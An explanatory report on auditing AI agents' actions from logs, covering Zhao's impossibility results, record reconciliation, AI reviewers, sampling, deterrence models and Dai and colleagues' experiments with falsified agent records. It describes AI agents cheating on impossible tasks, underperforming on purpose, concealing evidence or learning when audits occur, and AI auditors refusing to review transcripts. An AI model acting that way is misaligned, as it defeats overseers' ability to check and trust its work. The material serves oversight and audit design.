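The central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them.

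Suppose the shop claims that every production deletion in March had a grant from the data's owner. In one scenario, the agent deleted a single table and had a grant for it. In another, it also deleted "orders_2024" without a grant, and the harness wrote no entry. The agent's log is identical in both scenarios, so an auditor who has only that log and the list of grants cannot confirm the claim.

Zhao's corollary on coverage generalises this example. If a violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records that the rule uses, the rule can never return "supported". When the claim is false, that verdict would be wrong. When the claim is true, the same records could have come from an otherwise identical history with one added violation that the audited party left out of its log. The claim is false in that history, so the lemma applies.

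The corollary on authorisation covers policies under which a person must approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records fail to show such an approval for even one action, support is impossible. Zhao proves this with a second history in which the action ran without approval. The independent records can stay the same, since they never showed the approval, and the harness can write the same confirmation in both histories. An independent record that leaves out any of those arguments fails for the same reason. For example, a grant for "a database clean-up" would read the same whether the owner had agreed to lose "orders_2024" or a different table.

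The third corollary, on completeness, matters most for tamper-evident logs. If a violation could leave the independent records unchanged, then signatures, hash chains and even independently held checkpoints of the agent's log cannot justify a verdict of "supported". An action that the harness never logged changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so the log passes verification whether or not the action happened. Dai and colleagues produced such a case in an experiment, where a false log still passed verification.

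Some product claims are hard to reconcile with this result. *Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed permissions on agents' calls, keeps a chained log of its decisions with timestamped checkpoints. Its stated benefit is that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". The checkpoints can show that nobody has removed a recorded decision. To conclude that the log covers every action, the auditor would also need evidence that no action could bypass the system.

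### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

A single exception can refute the shop's claim. Suppose the agent's log and the database server's log both show the deletion of "orders_2024", and the change-management records are complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant. If those records contain no grant for that table, the claim is false in every history that fits the evidence. The deletion must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, and any grant would have been on file. The auditor can reach this verdict even if every other record from March is lost.

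An auditor might match 10,000 deletions to 10,000 valid grants and still be unable to support the claim that every deletion was authorized, because there may be another deletion that no record contains. The auditor also needs evidence that any violation would have left a trace, such as the log of a gateway that every deletion must pass through. Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee that the claim is supported.

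Zhao's model leaves out sampling and materiality, although real auditors check a sample and accept a small risk of error. A rule that tolerated a few mistakes could support more claims about recorded actions. But an auditor who samples from the agent's own log will never draw an action that the log omits, however large the sample is, so the sample has to come from a record that the agent does not write.

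### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's positive results depend on independent writers that record everything accurately. Real ones sometimes fail without anyone noticing. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026), a coding error stopped some sign-in events from reaching Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps between February and November 2025. Microsoft told customers in March 2026, more than three months after the fix. The events remained available in another Microsoft system, so customers could have found the gap by comparing the two.

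In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) performed documented administrative actions on agents and found that Microsoft's audit log missed some of them. Knowles also found that some gaps returned after a fix.

Logs can also lose events under heavy load, so they can be least complete when a machine is busiest. In stress tests by Rui Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, existing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of events, while their own system lost almost none. Those tests recorded low-level operating-system events, which are far more frequent than an agent's tool calls, so the percentages do not apply to a database log.

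The effect of a gap depends on which record has it. If the database server fails to log a deletion, the auditor may wrongly conclude that every deletion had a grant. If the change-management system loses the record of a grant, the auditor may wrongly accuse someone of acting without permission. An auditor should therefore confirm that the list of grants is complete before reporting a violation, and that the list of actions is complete before reporting that there were none.

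Even an accurate second writer cannot record actions that bypass it. The shop's database server logs every command it receives, but an agent with access to the cloud account could delete the database's disk without sending the server a command. Figuera's receipts have the same limit, since an action that reaches no participating service produces no receipt. The shop could narrow the gap by giving the only working credentials to a proxy that logs each request, and by checking that the agent's account has no rights over disks or backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also using hardware that attests which version of the gateway's software is running. They note that a stolen attestation key or an unmonitored channel would still leave a way around this protection.

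Separate ownership does not guarantee independence either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) observes that an outside auditor who reads the database log through the same connector as the agent inherits the connector's faults. A connector that returns only the first 1,000 rows would hide the rest from both. *vCause* (2026), a system for investigating attacks from logs kept in the cloud, assumes that the cloud service itself may insert, change or delete entries and return incomplete results.

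Two of the model's other assumptions are also open to doubt. A faulty harness may log an action that never ran, so the auditor also needs the database's record to establish that a violation took place. An approval from a signed-in account may not come from the account holder. A colleague might use an unlocked computer, or an agent that can operate its user's browser might approve its own request, and the authorisation server would record a valid approval in either case.

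The shop can test some of this with little effort. Someone outside the agent's team could create a dummy table in production, have the agent delete it under a known grant, and check that the deletion and the grant appear in the right logs. The test should cover every way the agent can delete data, and the shop should repeat it after software updates, since an update may leave the logs incomplete.

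## How an independent reviewer finds actions nobody approved

Once a company has tested its independent records, a reviewer can reconcile them to find actions that had no valid permission. Most of the difficulty comes earlier, in deciding what counts as a permission and getting records that the agent's own team did not prepare.

Zhao works through an example with invented records. A firm's agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents from it. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this statement as written, because it doesn't specify the period it covers, the form an approval must take or the records that would show one.

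### Fixing the question first

Before opening any log, the reviewer and the firm agree on a narrower claim and a rule for judging it.

| Item | Entry for the email case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3 |
| What P-7 requires | A grant from the authorisation server for that recipient and that attachment's hash, which a signed-in person approved before sending |
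| Records and their owners | The agent's log, from the team that runs the agent; the grant log, from the identity team; the mail gateway's delivery log, from the IT department |
| Contradicted if | At least one email in scope violated P-7. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period |
| Supported if | The delivery log is complete for March and every email in scope has a valid grant |
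| Undecidable | In all other cases, and the reviewer reports which record was missing |

The new claim does not cover emails without attachments, and under it a person can approve several documents for one recipient at once. Grants that the agent obtains for itself do not count, so the reviewer has to check both whether a grant exists and who approved it.

Agreeing on the rule first stops either side from changing it to fit the results. Otherwise, if the reviewer found an email supported only by a click in the agent's chat window, the firm might argue that a click had always been enough. The policy's version matters for the same reason. A looser version from April would not excuse an email sent in March. Zhao adapts this order of work from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which auditors check that they have suitable criteria and can obtain evidence before they accept an assignment.

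### Matching the records in both directions

The reviewer gets each log from the people who run the system that wrote it, checks that it covers the whole of March, and then compares the three:

1. For every email in the agent's log, look for a delivery in the gateway's log. If there is none, the email may have failed to send, or the entry may be false.
2. For every delivery from the agent's account, look for an entry in the agent's log. If there is none, the log is missing an action or someone else used the account.
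3. For every delivery, look for a grant with the same recipient and attachment hash. A person must have approved it before the email went out, and it must still have been valid at that moment.
4. For every grant, look for a delivery. A grant without one is usually harmless, because people change their minds, but the email may have left by a route that the gateway does not cover.

Step 3 finds the unapproved emails. The other steps test whether the lists are complete enough to rely on. A short program can do the matching if the three logs share an identifier for each email.

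### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao varies what the reviewer has to work with and asks what verdict follows each time.

In State A, the reviewer has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. This shows that the agent has wider rights than it needs, since its task involves a single outside lawyer. But the configuration contains no emails, so the reviewer can't check the claim about March without logs of what the agent sent and what people approved.

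State B adds the three logs, whose records of email tx-19 match. The authorisation server recorded that user Alvarez approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, citing that grant, and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15. The recipient is the same in all three logs, and so is the attachment's hash, which the gateway computed for itself. This email met the policy, but it would have failed if the approval had come at 10:02:16, after delivery, with every other detail unchanged. The claim about the whole month still needs a match for every other delivery.

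The gateway delivered the email in State C, tx-23, to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. This contradicts the claim about March. A matching grant would have made the email compliant, and a gap in the server's log would have made the case undecidable. The finding does not establish who is to blame.

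In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 has neither a grant nor a shared identifier, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. The email is undecidable, though a backup of the missing hour could settle it. Zhao wants the reviewer to report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, because otherwise losing a log would be an easy way to escape a worse verdict.

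In State E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails. The gateway shows four from the same account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. This resembles State C, except that a person may have used the account, and the policy covers only emails the agent sent. The valid signatures do not show who sent the fourth email. If the gateway had recorded which program sent it, the reviewer would know whether the agent violated the policy or the email fell outside the claim.

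If all these emails belonged to the same March, the overall verdict would be "contradicted" because of tx-23, and the reviewer would list tx-31 and the fourth email as unresolved. Zhao has not tested how reliably reviewers reach such verdicts. To test this, researchers would plant known violations, delete some records, and count the correct verdicts and the false accusations.

### What independence requires in practice

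Separate duties rule out Alvarez, who approved some of the emails, and also any colleague who shares responsibility for the agent's results.

The reviewer's credentials have to be separate too. The reviewer needs read-only accounts on the authorisation server and the gateway, and the agent's team must not have permission to change the logs there. All three logs in the email case belong to the same firm. If one cloud administrator can edit all of them, matching entries are reliable only if that administrator can be trusted.

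The reviewer also needs direct access to the records, since a team that prepares its own extract can leave things out, accidentally or deliberately. Even an honest extract may be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a verification company that computed hashes of public web pages. In 74 cases its software stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so each hash was correct but covered only the beginning of a page. The paper therefore recommends that every important record come with a statement of whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

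Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on the findings. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat a log as evidence for accountability, which requires a body that can question the people responsible, judge their conduct and demand corrections. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 4 clearly described independent checking of results, and 1 clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. Their sample favoured documents with more technical detail, and companies may have unpublished controls.

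Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a similar gap at the leading AI developers. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI studied the developers' public disclosures and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. At the firm with the email agent, each exception would need an owner, a deadline and someone who can suspend the agent's email access.

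### Internal teams, outside auditors and automated reviewers

An internal team knows the systems, can check them every week and can quickly find out why a record is missing, but it may answer to the same manager as the agent's team. An outside auditor has less to lose by reporting bad news, although the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Outside auditors also visit less often and need help to understand the records.

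*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* scores such arrangements from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The lowest score becomes the overall grade. The paper compares three ways to audit an agent that checks invoices:

- The agent reports on itself every month. This scores 0 on every question.
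- An internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent based on the same family of models, using the provider's logs. The grade is still 0, because a hidden instruction that deceived the first agent would probably deceive the second.
- An outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules and signed records from protected hardware. The grade is 2, and only an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays could reach 3.

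By the paper's calculation, the internal audit would expose 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle detect. This figure assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the first and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. No one has measured either percentage for a real audit. Most of the loss comes from the choice of reviewing software rather than from the team being internal. An internal team could avoid sharing a model with the agent by using a simple program to compare the gateway's log with the grant log.

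Automated reviewers can handle volumes that people cannot. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has a model review about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with results about 30 minutes later, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. A language model can also recognise misconduct that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks they could pass only by cheating. An AI judge caught all 55 cheats, whereas fixed rules applied to a record outside the agents' control caught 27. Each wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, though most of those flags pointed to real oddities, such as forbidden attempts to use the network. The fixed rules did badly because a program can cheat on a test in many different ways. A fixed rule can much more easily check whether an email has a grant.

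AI reviewers sometimes refuse to review a transcript. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, wanted to test two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as auditors of agent transcripts, but both declined. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), one configuration of the auditing model refused to judge 14 unsafe runs and only one safe run. An operator who discards refusals as errors would miss some unsafe runs, so a person should review each refusal.

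Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect because their mistakes can overlap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent reviewers. Help Net Security reports a related problem with human reviewers, who tend to accept an agent's stated intention when they read its explanation of the work. It therefore makes sense to match the records before reading the agent's account of them, and to have a named person sign the final opinion.

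### Sampling, false alarms and complete matching

If a share p of actions is unapproved and a reviewer checks n actions at random, the chance of finding at least one unapproved action is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n sampled actions were approved. The table shows the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved action, assuming the reviewer recognises every such action in the sample.

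| Share of actions unapproved | Sample needed | Unapproved actions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action needs 100 hours to check a sample of 3,000. One unapproved action in the sample would disprove the claim that every action was approved, but sampling is a poor way to find the others. If 1,000 of a million actions were unapproved, the sample would contain three of them on average. If the reviewer finds none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the million actions were unapproved, but that could still be almost 1,000 actions. If the only unapproved action was a disastrous deletion, the sample would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

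An automated reviewer can read all million actions, but false alarms then become the main problem. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 alerts about approved actions. If the reviewer also catches 800 of the 1,000 unapproved actions, only about one alert in 13 is genuine, and checking every alert at five minutes each takes about 900 hours.

Current AI reviewers may do worse than that. Hall and Thompson tested five models on transcripts that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a test and about 80% of cases in which an agent deliberately underperformed. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 50,000 false alerts. Hall and Thompson find the models useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Even the estimates can be expensive. The outside investigators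 of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of agents' records.

Filtering what the auditing model reads can reduce the computing bill. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a filter that decides when to call the model. In two simulated systems, it cut the text the model processed by 82% and 86%, caught all the attacks and raised no false alarms. But each system had only ten harmless runs, and by the formula above, ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

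Complete automatic matching avoids much of this trouble. A program can compare a million email deliveries with the grant log and list every delivery without a grant, so a rare violation is as easy to find as a common one. Matching is better than sampling when the rule depends only on fields that both logs contain, both logs are complete, and even one violation matters. Matching also produces false alarms. If 0.5% of the emails lack an identifier, 5,000 may need checking by hand. These alerts stop once the harness logs the identifier on every email.

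Matching cannot show whether an approval was sensible, nor can it apply rules that depend on meaning, such as Zhao's example of a policy against disclosing identifying information. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, notes that a user might approve 47 separate operations that together produce a result the user never wanted. Each operation would still match its approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, warns that when several agents share a task, a reviewer may understand every agent's log and still struggle to work out what the whole system did, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread across the agents.

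A reviewer can therefore use a program to match every action to its permission, then have people read a random sample of the approved work. The sample should consist of whole tasks, because a reader who sees only operation 31 of 47 is unlikely to notice what the sequence was leading to.

### Do random audits deter agents?

Reviews find violations after they happen, but the prospect of a review might also prevent them. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) study this with an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding the evidence. The company that trains the agent decides how often to audit and how heavily the training objective penalises a detected violation.

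Suppose an agent gains 100 points more from a violation than from the authorised action, and loses 1,000 points if the violation is detected. If the evidence always survives, auditing more than 10% of actions makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. With a penalty of 100,000 points, auditing just over 0.1% is enough. Fines are limited by what a human offender can pay, but a training objective can include a penalty of any size, so audits of AI agents could in principle be very rare.

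Gans and Holden prove that rare audits deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must have no way to learn in advance which actions will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward.

The result is more complicated if the agent can conceal what it did. Suppose the penalty is still 1,000, but the agent can give up 10 points for a 90% chance of destroying the evidence.

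| Share of actions audited | Expected points, open violation | Expected points, concealed violation | Chance that an audit catches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 89 | 1%, because it violates openly |
| 5% | 50 | 85 | 0.5%, because it conceals |

Here, auditing five times as many actions halves the chance of catching the agent. The extra audits would deter agents with less to gain, but those that still break the rules have more reason to hide it. If a company finds fewer violations after increasing its audits, it therefore cannot tell from that number alone whether fewer occurred. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* reaches a related result for regulated firms, which may respond to a sanction by redesigning the harmful practice. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can add to the regulator's work without reducing the harm.

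A penalty of 100,000 points would still deter this agent if the company audited just over 0.9% of actions. But if the agent could give up 20 points to destroy all the evidence, it would still gain 80 points, regardless of the penalty or how often the company audited. Gans and Holden conclude that the company must then protect the evidence, reduce what the agent gains from violations, or increase what it must give up to conceal them. A gateway log that the agent cannot reach protects the evidence.

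Auditing is also less effective when the agent knows in advance which actions will be audited. If the agent can give up 20 points to learn whether an action will be audited, it can break the rules only when it is safe. The reviewer then has to audit at least 80% of actions to remove this incentive. A larger penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) show in *Blindfold* that such a leak also ruins the auditor's estimates. In one simulation, an auditor checked a random 20% of runs, and the agent was told in advance which ones. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all runs, but the auditor's estimate was zero. On a monitor they built, even a silent audit slowed the system enough to be visible in the timestamps. They have not shown that real models exploit such delays, though gpt-4.1-mini did follow a planted instruction to skip the violation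 whenever it saw an audit notice. Auditing a larger share of runs does not make the estimate valid again. Choosing the sample after each action is complete prevents the leak, so the reviewer of the March emails does not have this problem.

Credit for stopping matters most when a task has no authorised solution. If success earns 100 points, stopping earns nothing and detection only cancels the reward, an agent that cheats still averages one point with a 99% chance of detection, which is more than it would get by stopping. If it earns 30 points for stopping and reporting that it cannot finish, cheating has the higher average score only when the chance of detection is below 70%. The credit has to stay modest, or agents will give up on hard tasks they could have completed honestly.

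The model assumes that the agent understands the audit odds and picks the action that scores best under its objective. Real agents may not behave like this, and Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) adds that agents that watch others break rules without consequence would expect detection to be less likely, so deterrence would fade unless they saw some real detections.

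Ghosh's experiments only partly fit the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. It cheated on 8 when Ghosh added a sentence to its instructions saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when the sentence mentioned a human reviewer, and on 6 when it said "This session is recorded." None of these sentences mentioned a penalty. Sonnet 5.5 cheated only once when the instructions told it not to write special cases for the tests, without mentioning review or recording. For Sonnet 5.5, at least, a clear rule did as much as the threat of an audit. Ghosh also offered a channel that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used it, but four cases are too few to show that concealment did not increase.

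Deterrence of this kind would also do little to help the online shop whose agent deleted "orders_2024". The shop bought its agent and cannot change the objective it was trained on. The deletion came from a wrong server name, and a penalty cannot deter an agent from an action it treats as allowed.

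## Experiments on whether a reviewer can trust an agent's own record

A reviewer who has no gateway log or grant log can only read the agent's own record and judge whether to believe it. Dai and colleagues tested how well this works in a study that appeared in September 2026 and was revised in November. They inspected what agent software records, falsified some records, and asked AI models and people to judge them. They then compared the records with a separate log kept outside the harness.

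### What sixteen frameworks keep

The study's audit covered sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and SWE-agent. None keeps a log that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. Three keep an append-only audit log, but an outsider has to trust the software that wrote it. The other thirteen have no such log. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no lasting records of individual sessions or rewrote or deleted those records in normal operation.

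AI models did most of this reading. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework three times and had to cite a file and line for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the work and also found no qualifying log. Two people rechecked 33 of the audit's scores, none of them for the audit log, and agreed with 26, just short of the researchers' 80% standard. The finding that no framework has a qualifying log therefore rests on the models' reading of the code, and one counterexample would refute it. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source is not public, and it does not cover any outside logging that companies add.

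### False records that pass verification

Dai and colleagues used 28 runs of aider, an open-source coding assistant, to show that a hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false from the start. In 14 runs, they modified aider so that it never recorded the model's first reply. In the other 14, the modified version added a fabricated closing paragraph in which the model appeared to report that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

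This does not conflict with the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, who altered entries only after their recorder had stored them.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it rejected all 14, apparently because the paragraph mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. But it also rejected 5 of 13 faithful records and only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, so it could barely tell records with a missing reply from faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of 14 faithful records, so its rejections are nearly useless.

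### How the benchmark works

The main experiment used five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, with a seven-minute limit per run. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 later runs on three of the harnesses used GPT-5.5.

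Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then acted as readers. Each received the harness's record and two items that the benchmark itself wrote: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The reader had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault in the code and say whether the agent had fixed it, quoting passages as evidence. In a separate test, it had to judge whether someone had altered the record.

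A program found each quoted passage and labelled it by who had written it, ignoring what the reader said about it. Passages from the agent's own messages counted as narration, while tool output and the benchmark's two items counted as corroboration. In one record, for example, tool output listing a test file as unchanged counts as corroboration, and the model's next message, saying that all checks pass, counts as narration.

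This rule is generous, because the harness also recorded the tool output and could have changed it. Only the two benchmark items were independent of the harness, and they made up 16% to 22% of the readers' citations in the primary runs. Five people checked the labels on 100 passages and agreed with 82. In seven of the disagreements, they considered the passage narration, but the program had accepted it as corroboration. In ten, they could not find the passage, though the program had matched it word for word.

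### What the readers noticed

The table shows the results for the primary runs.

| Reader | Named the fault | Share of its evidence it called corroborated | Share the rule labelled corroborated | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
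| People | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

Records help a reader find out what went wrong. With only the final code, the models named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs. Three models graded the answers by majority vote, and the exact percentages depend on that grading. The strictest grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also one of the readers. Its grades alone would have put Sonnet 5 at only 72% and Gemini at 49%, but all three graders ranked the readers in the same order. Five people also judged each of 14 runs. A majority named the fault in 11 of them, although only 41 of the 70 individual answers were right.

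The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence, overstating the corroborated share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Dai and colleagues predicted that the gap would appear again in the GPT-5.5 runs, and for Sonnet 5 it was 30 points. An audit report by one of these models could therefore identify the right fault but present the agent's own statements as independent confirmation.

For the alteration test, the researchers altered 115 copies of records, removing a message from 46, rewriting one in 28 and adding one to 41. They refined the script that made the changes until Sonnet 5, comparing the altered and original copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The readers then saw one copy at a time, as an auditor would.

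Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the clean records. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag eight or nine of them along with more than 400 clean ones. Sonnet 5 would flag about five, along with about 50 clean ones. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a missing message and 20% of the clean ones, so it detected omissions barely better than chance. Twenty people also judged the copies, with three people judging each copy. Their majority verdicts caught 42 of the 115 alterations, including only 7 of the 28 rewrites.

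Stronger models have come out since and might do better, particularly at detecting additions that contradict the rest of a record. But Zhao proved that no model can detect an omission if an honest run could have produced the remaining record.

### Matching the record with an outside ledger

The alternative to a better reviewer is a separate system outside the harness that records the same events. Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed a logger at each of these points. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and a second program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to an append-only ledger outside the harness.

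A script then split the harness's record into units, such as one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call or one tool's output, and compared them with the ledger. Units found only in the ledger were omissions from the record, and units found only in the record were inventions or rewrites. In the aider runs with the invented paragraph, the ledger held the model's real reply but nothing that matched the paragraph, so the script reported the paragraph.

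Each record format needed its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines, and some needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes. Researchers can keep adding exemptions until the false alarms stop, which makes false alarms harder to measure, so the tests differ in how strong their evidence is.

| Test | False records found | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
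| Aider records falsified as they were written | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records from the DeepSeek runs, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 of 115 with only those named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers committed every rule and exemption before those records existed. To check that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, they also compared 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the script flagged all 199.

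Next, they gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger entries and asked it to add a false passage that the script would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated genuine text from the same record succeeded, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained the passage, not how many times. After a one-line repair, the script caught all 50 attempts in a second round. The repair also made it flag 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

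If the harness changes a tool's output before the model sees it, a log of model traffic also records the false version. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing test results to passing ones for both the model and this log. The process log exposed the change because it contained the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It did so in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

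Giving the ledger to the AI readers helped much less than matching it by script. Their success rate at naming faults changed by about two points or less. In two runs with the falsified test results, Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the record, but reported the fault as fixed when it also had the ledger.

Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it. For the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of calls, so the rest could not be checked against a copy outside the operator's control. Keeping the ledger added modest overhead. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

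### Tool calls that nobody knew were missing

The matching also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. During the GPT-5.5 runs, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, across 19 of the 28 runs, are missing from the saved records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time, so it discarded 21 calls that arrived with others. It rejected another 14 because they contained an argument it does not support, and the remaining 2 are unexplained. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model so that it could try again, but saved neither the calls nor the rejections.

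These were mostly refused attempts, so discarding them hides little of what the agent changed, but it could badly mislead a reviewer about what the agent tried. If a harness discarded the first attempt in Nian and colleagues' email example in this way, the record would not show that the agent had worked around a policy check.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records from the three sets of runs had a missing or mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those 33 records.

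### How far the results apply

The experiments took place in a sandbox where the researchers could see everything. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the agents could reach the outside world only through the logging proxy, and none could email a customer or delete a table on a remote server. If the online shop had used such a proxy, the proxy would have recorded the model's request to delete "orders_2024", but the shop would still need the database server's log to confirm the deletion. It would also need the grant log to check whether anyone had permitted the deletion. The study tested whether records were true and complete, not whether anyone had permitted the actions.

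Even in the sandbox, the ledger did not cover everything. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so it cannot be checked against the traffic log. One of the two alterations missed in the 84 runs changed such an output, a final test result, from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The script also ignored the prompts that harnesses write.

A program made one alteration to each record, and nobody knows how closely these resemble changes made by a real intruder or an ordinary bug. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 did involve altered transcripts. The alterations were easier to spot than the side-by-side test with Sonnet 5 suggested, since DeepSeek V4 Pro picked out the altered copy 61% of the time. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers and worked at the same institution, so professional auditors might do better. Dai and colleagues registered their predictions and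 published the failures, and 45 of the 59 predictions for the later experiments held as written.

The closest earlier benchmark, *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), tests whether the evidence is enough to reconstruct a particular decision, which is nearer to the question of authorisation. But according to Dai and colleagues, it uses synthetic records in a standardised form. Neither benchmark tests the approval records of a working company.

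### Gaps in deployed products' logs

Customers of a commercial agent usually can't put a proxy between the agent and its model, so they depend on the vendor's log. Microsoft tells customers that it automatically records Copilot interactions and administrative activities once they enable auditing. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file that the audit log didn't name. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he found the gap by chance while testing another product and could then reproduce it at will.

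These logs lacked the fact that a reviewer would need, though nobody had tampered with them. The audit log also had no second entry to compare them with, because by design it lists a file that Copilot reads under the Copilot interaction and not as an ordinary file access by the user.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and completed its fix in August 2025. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, first because customers had nothing to install and then because the fault was not "critical". It also told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the log did name the files, but a company that never heard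 of the fault would have no reason to doubt its older logs.

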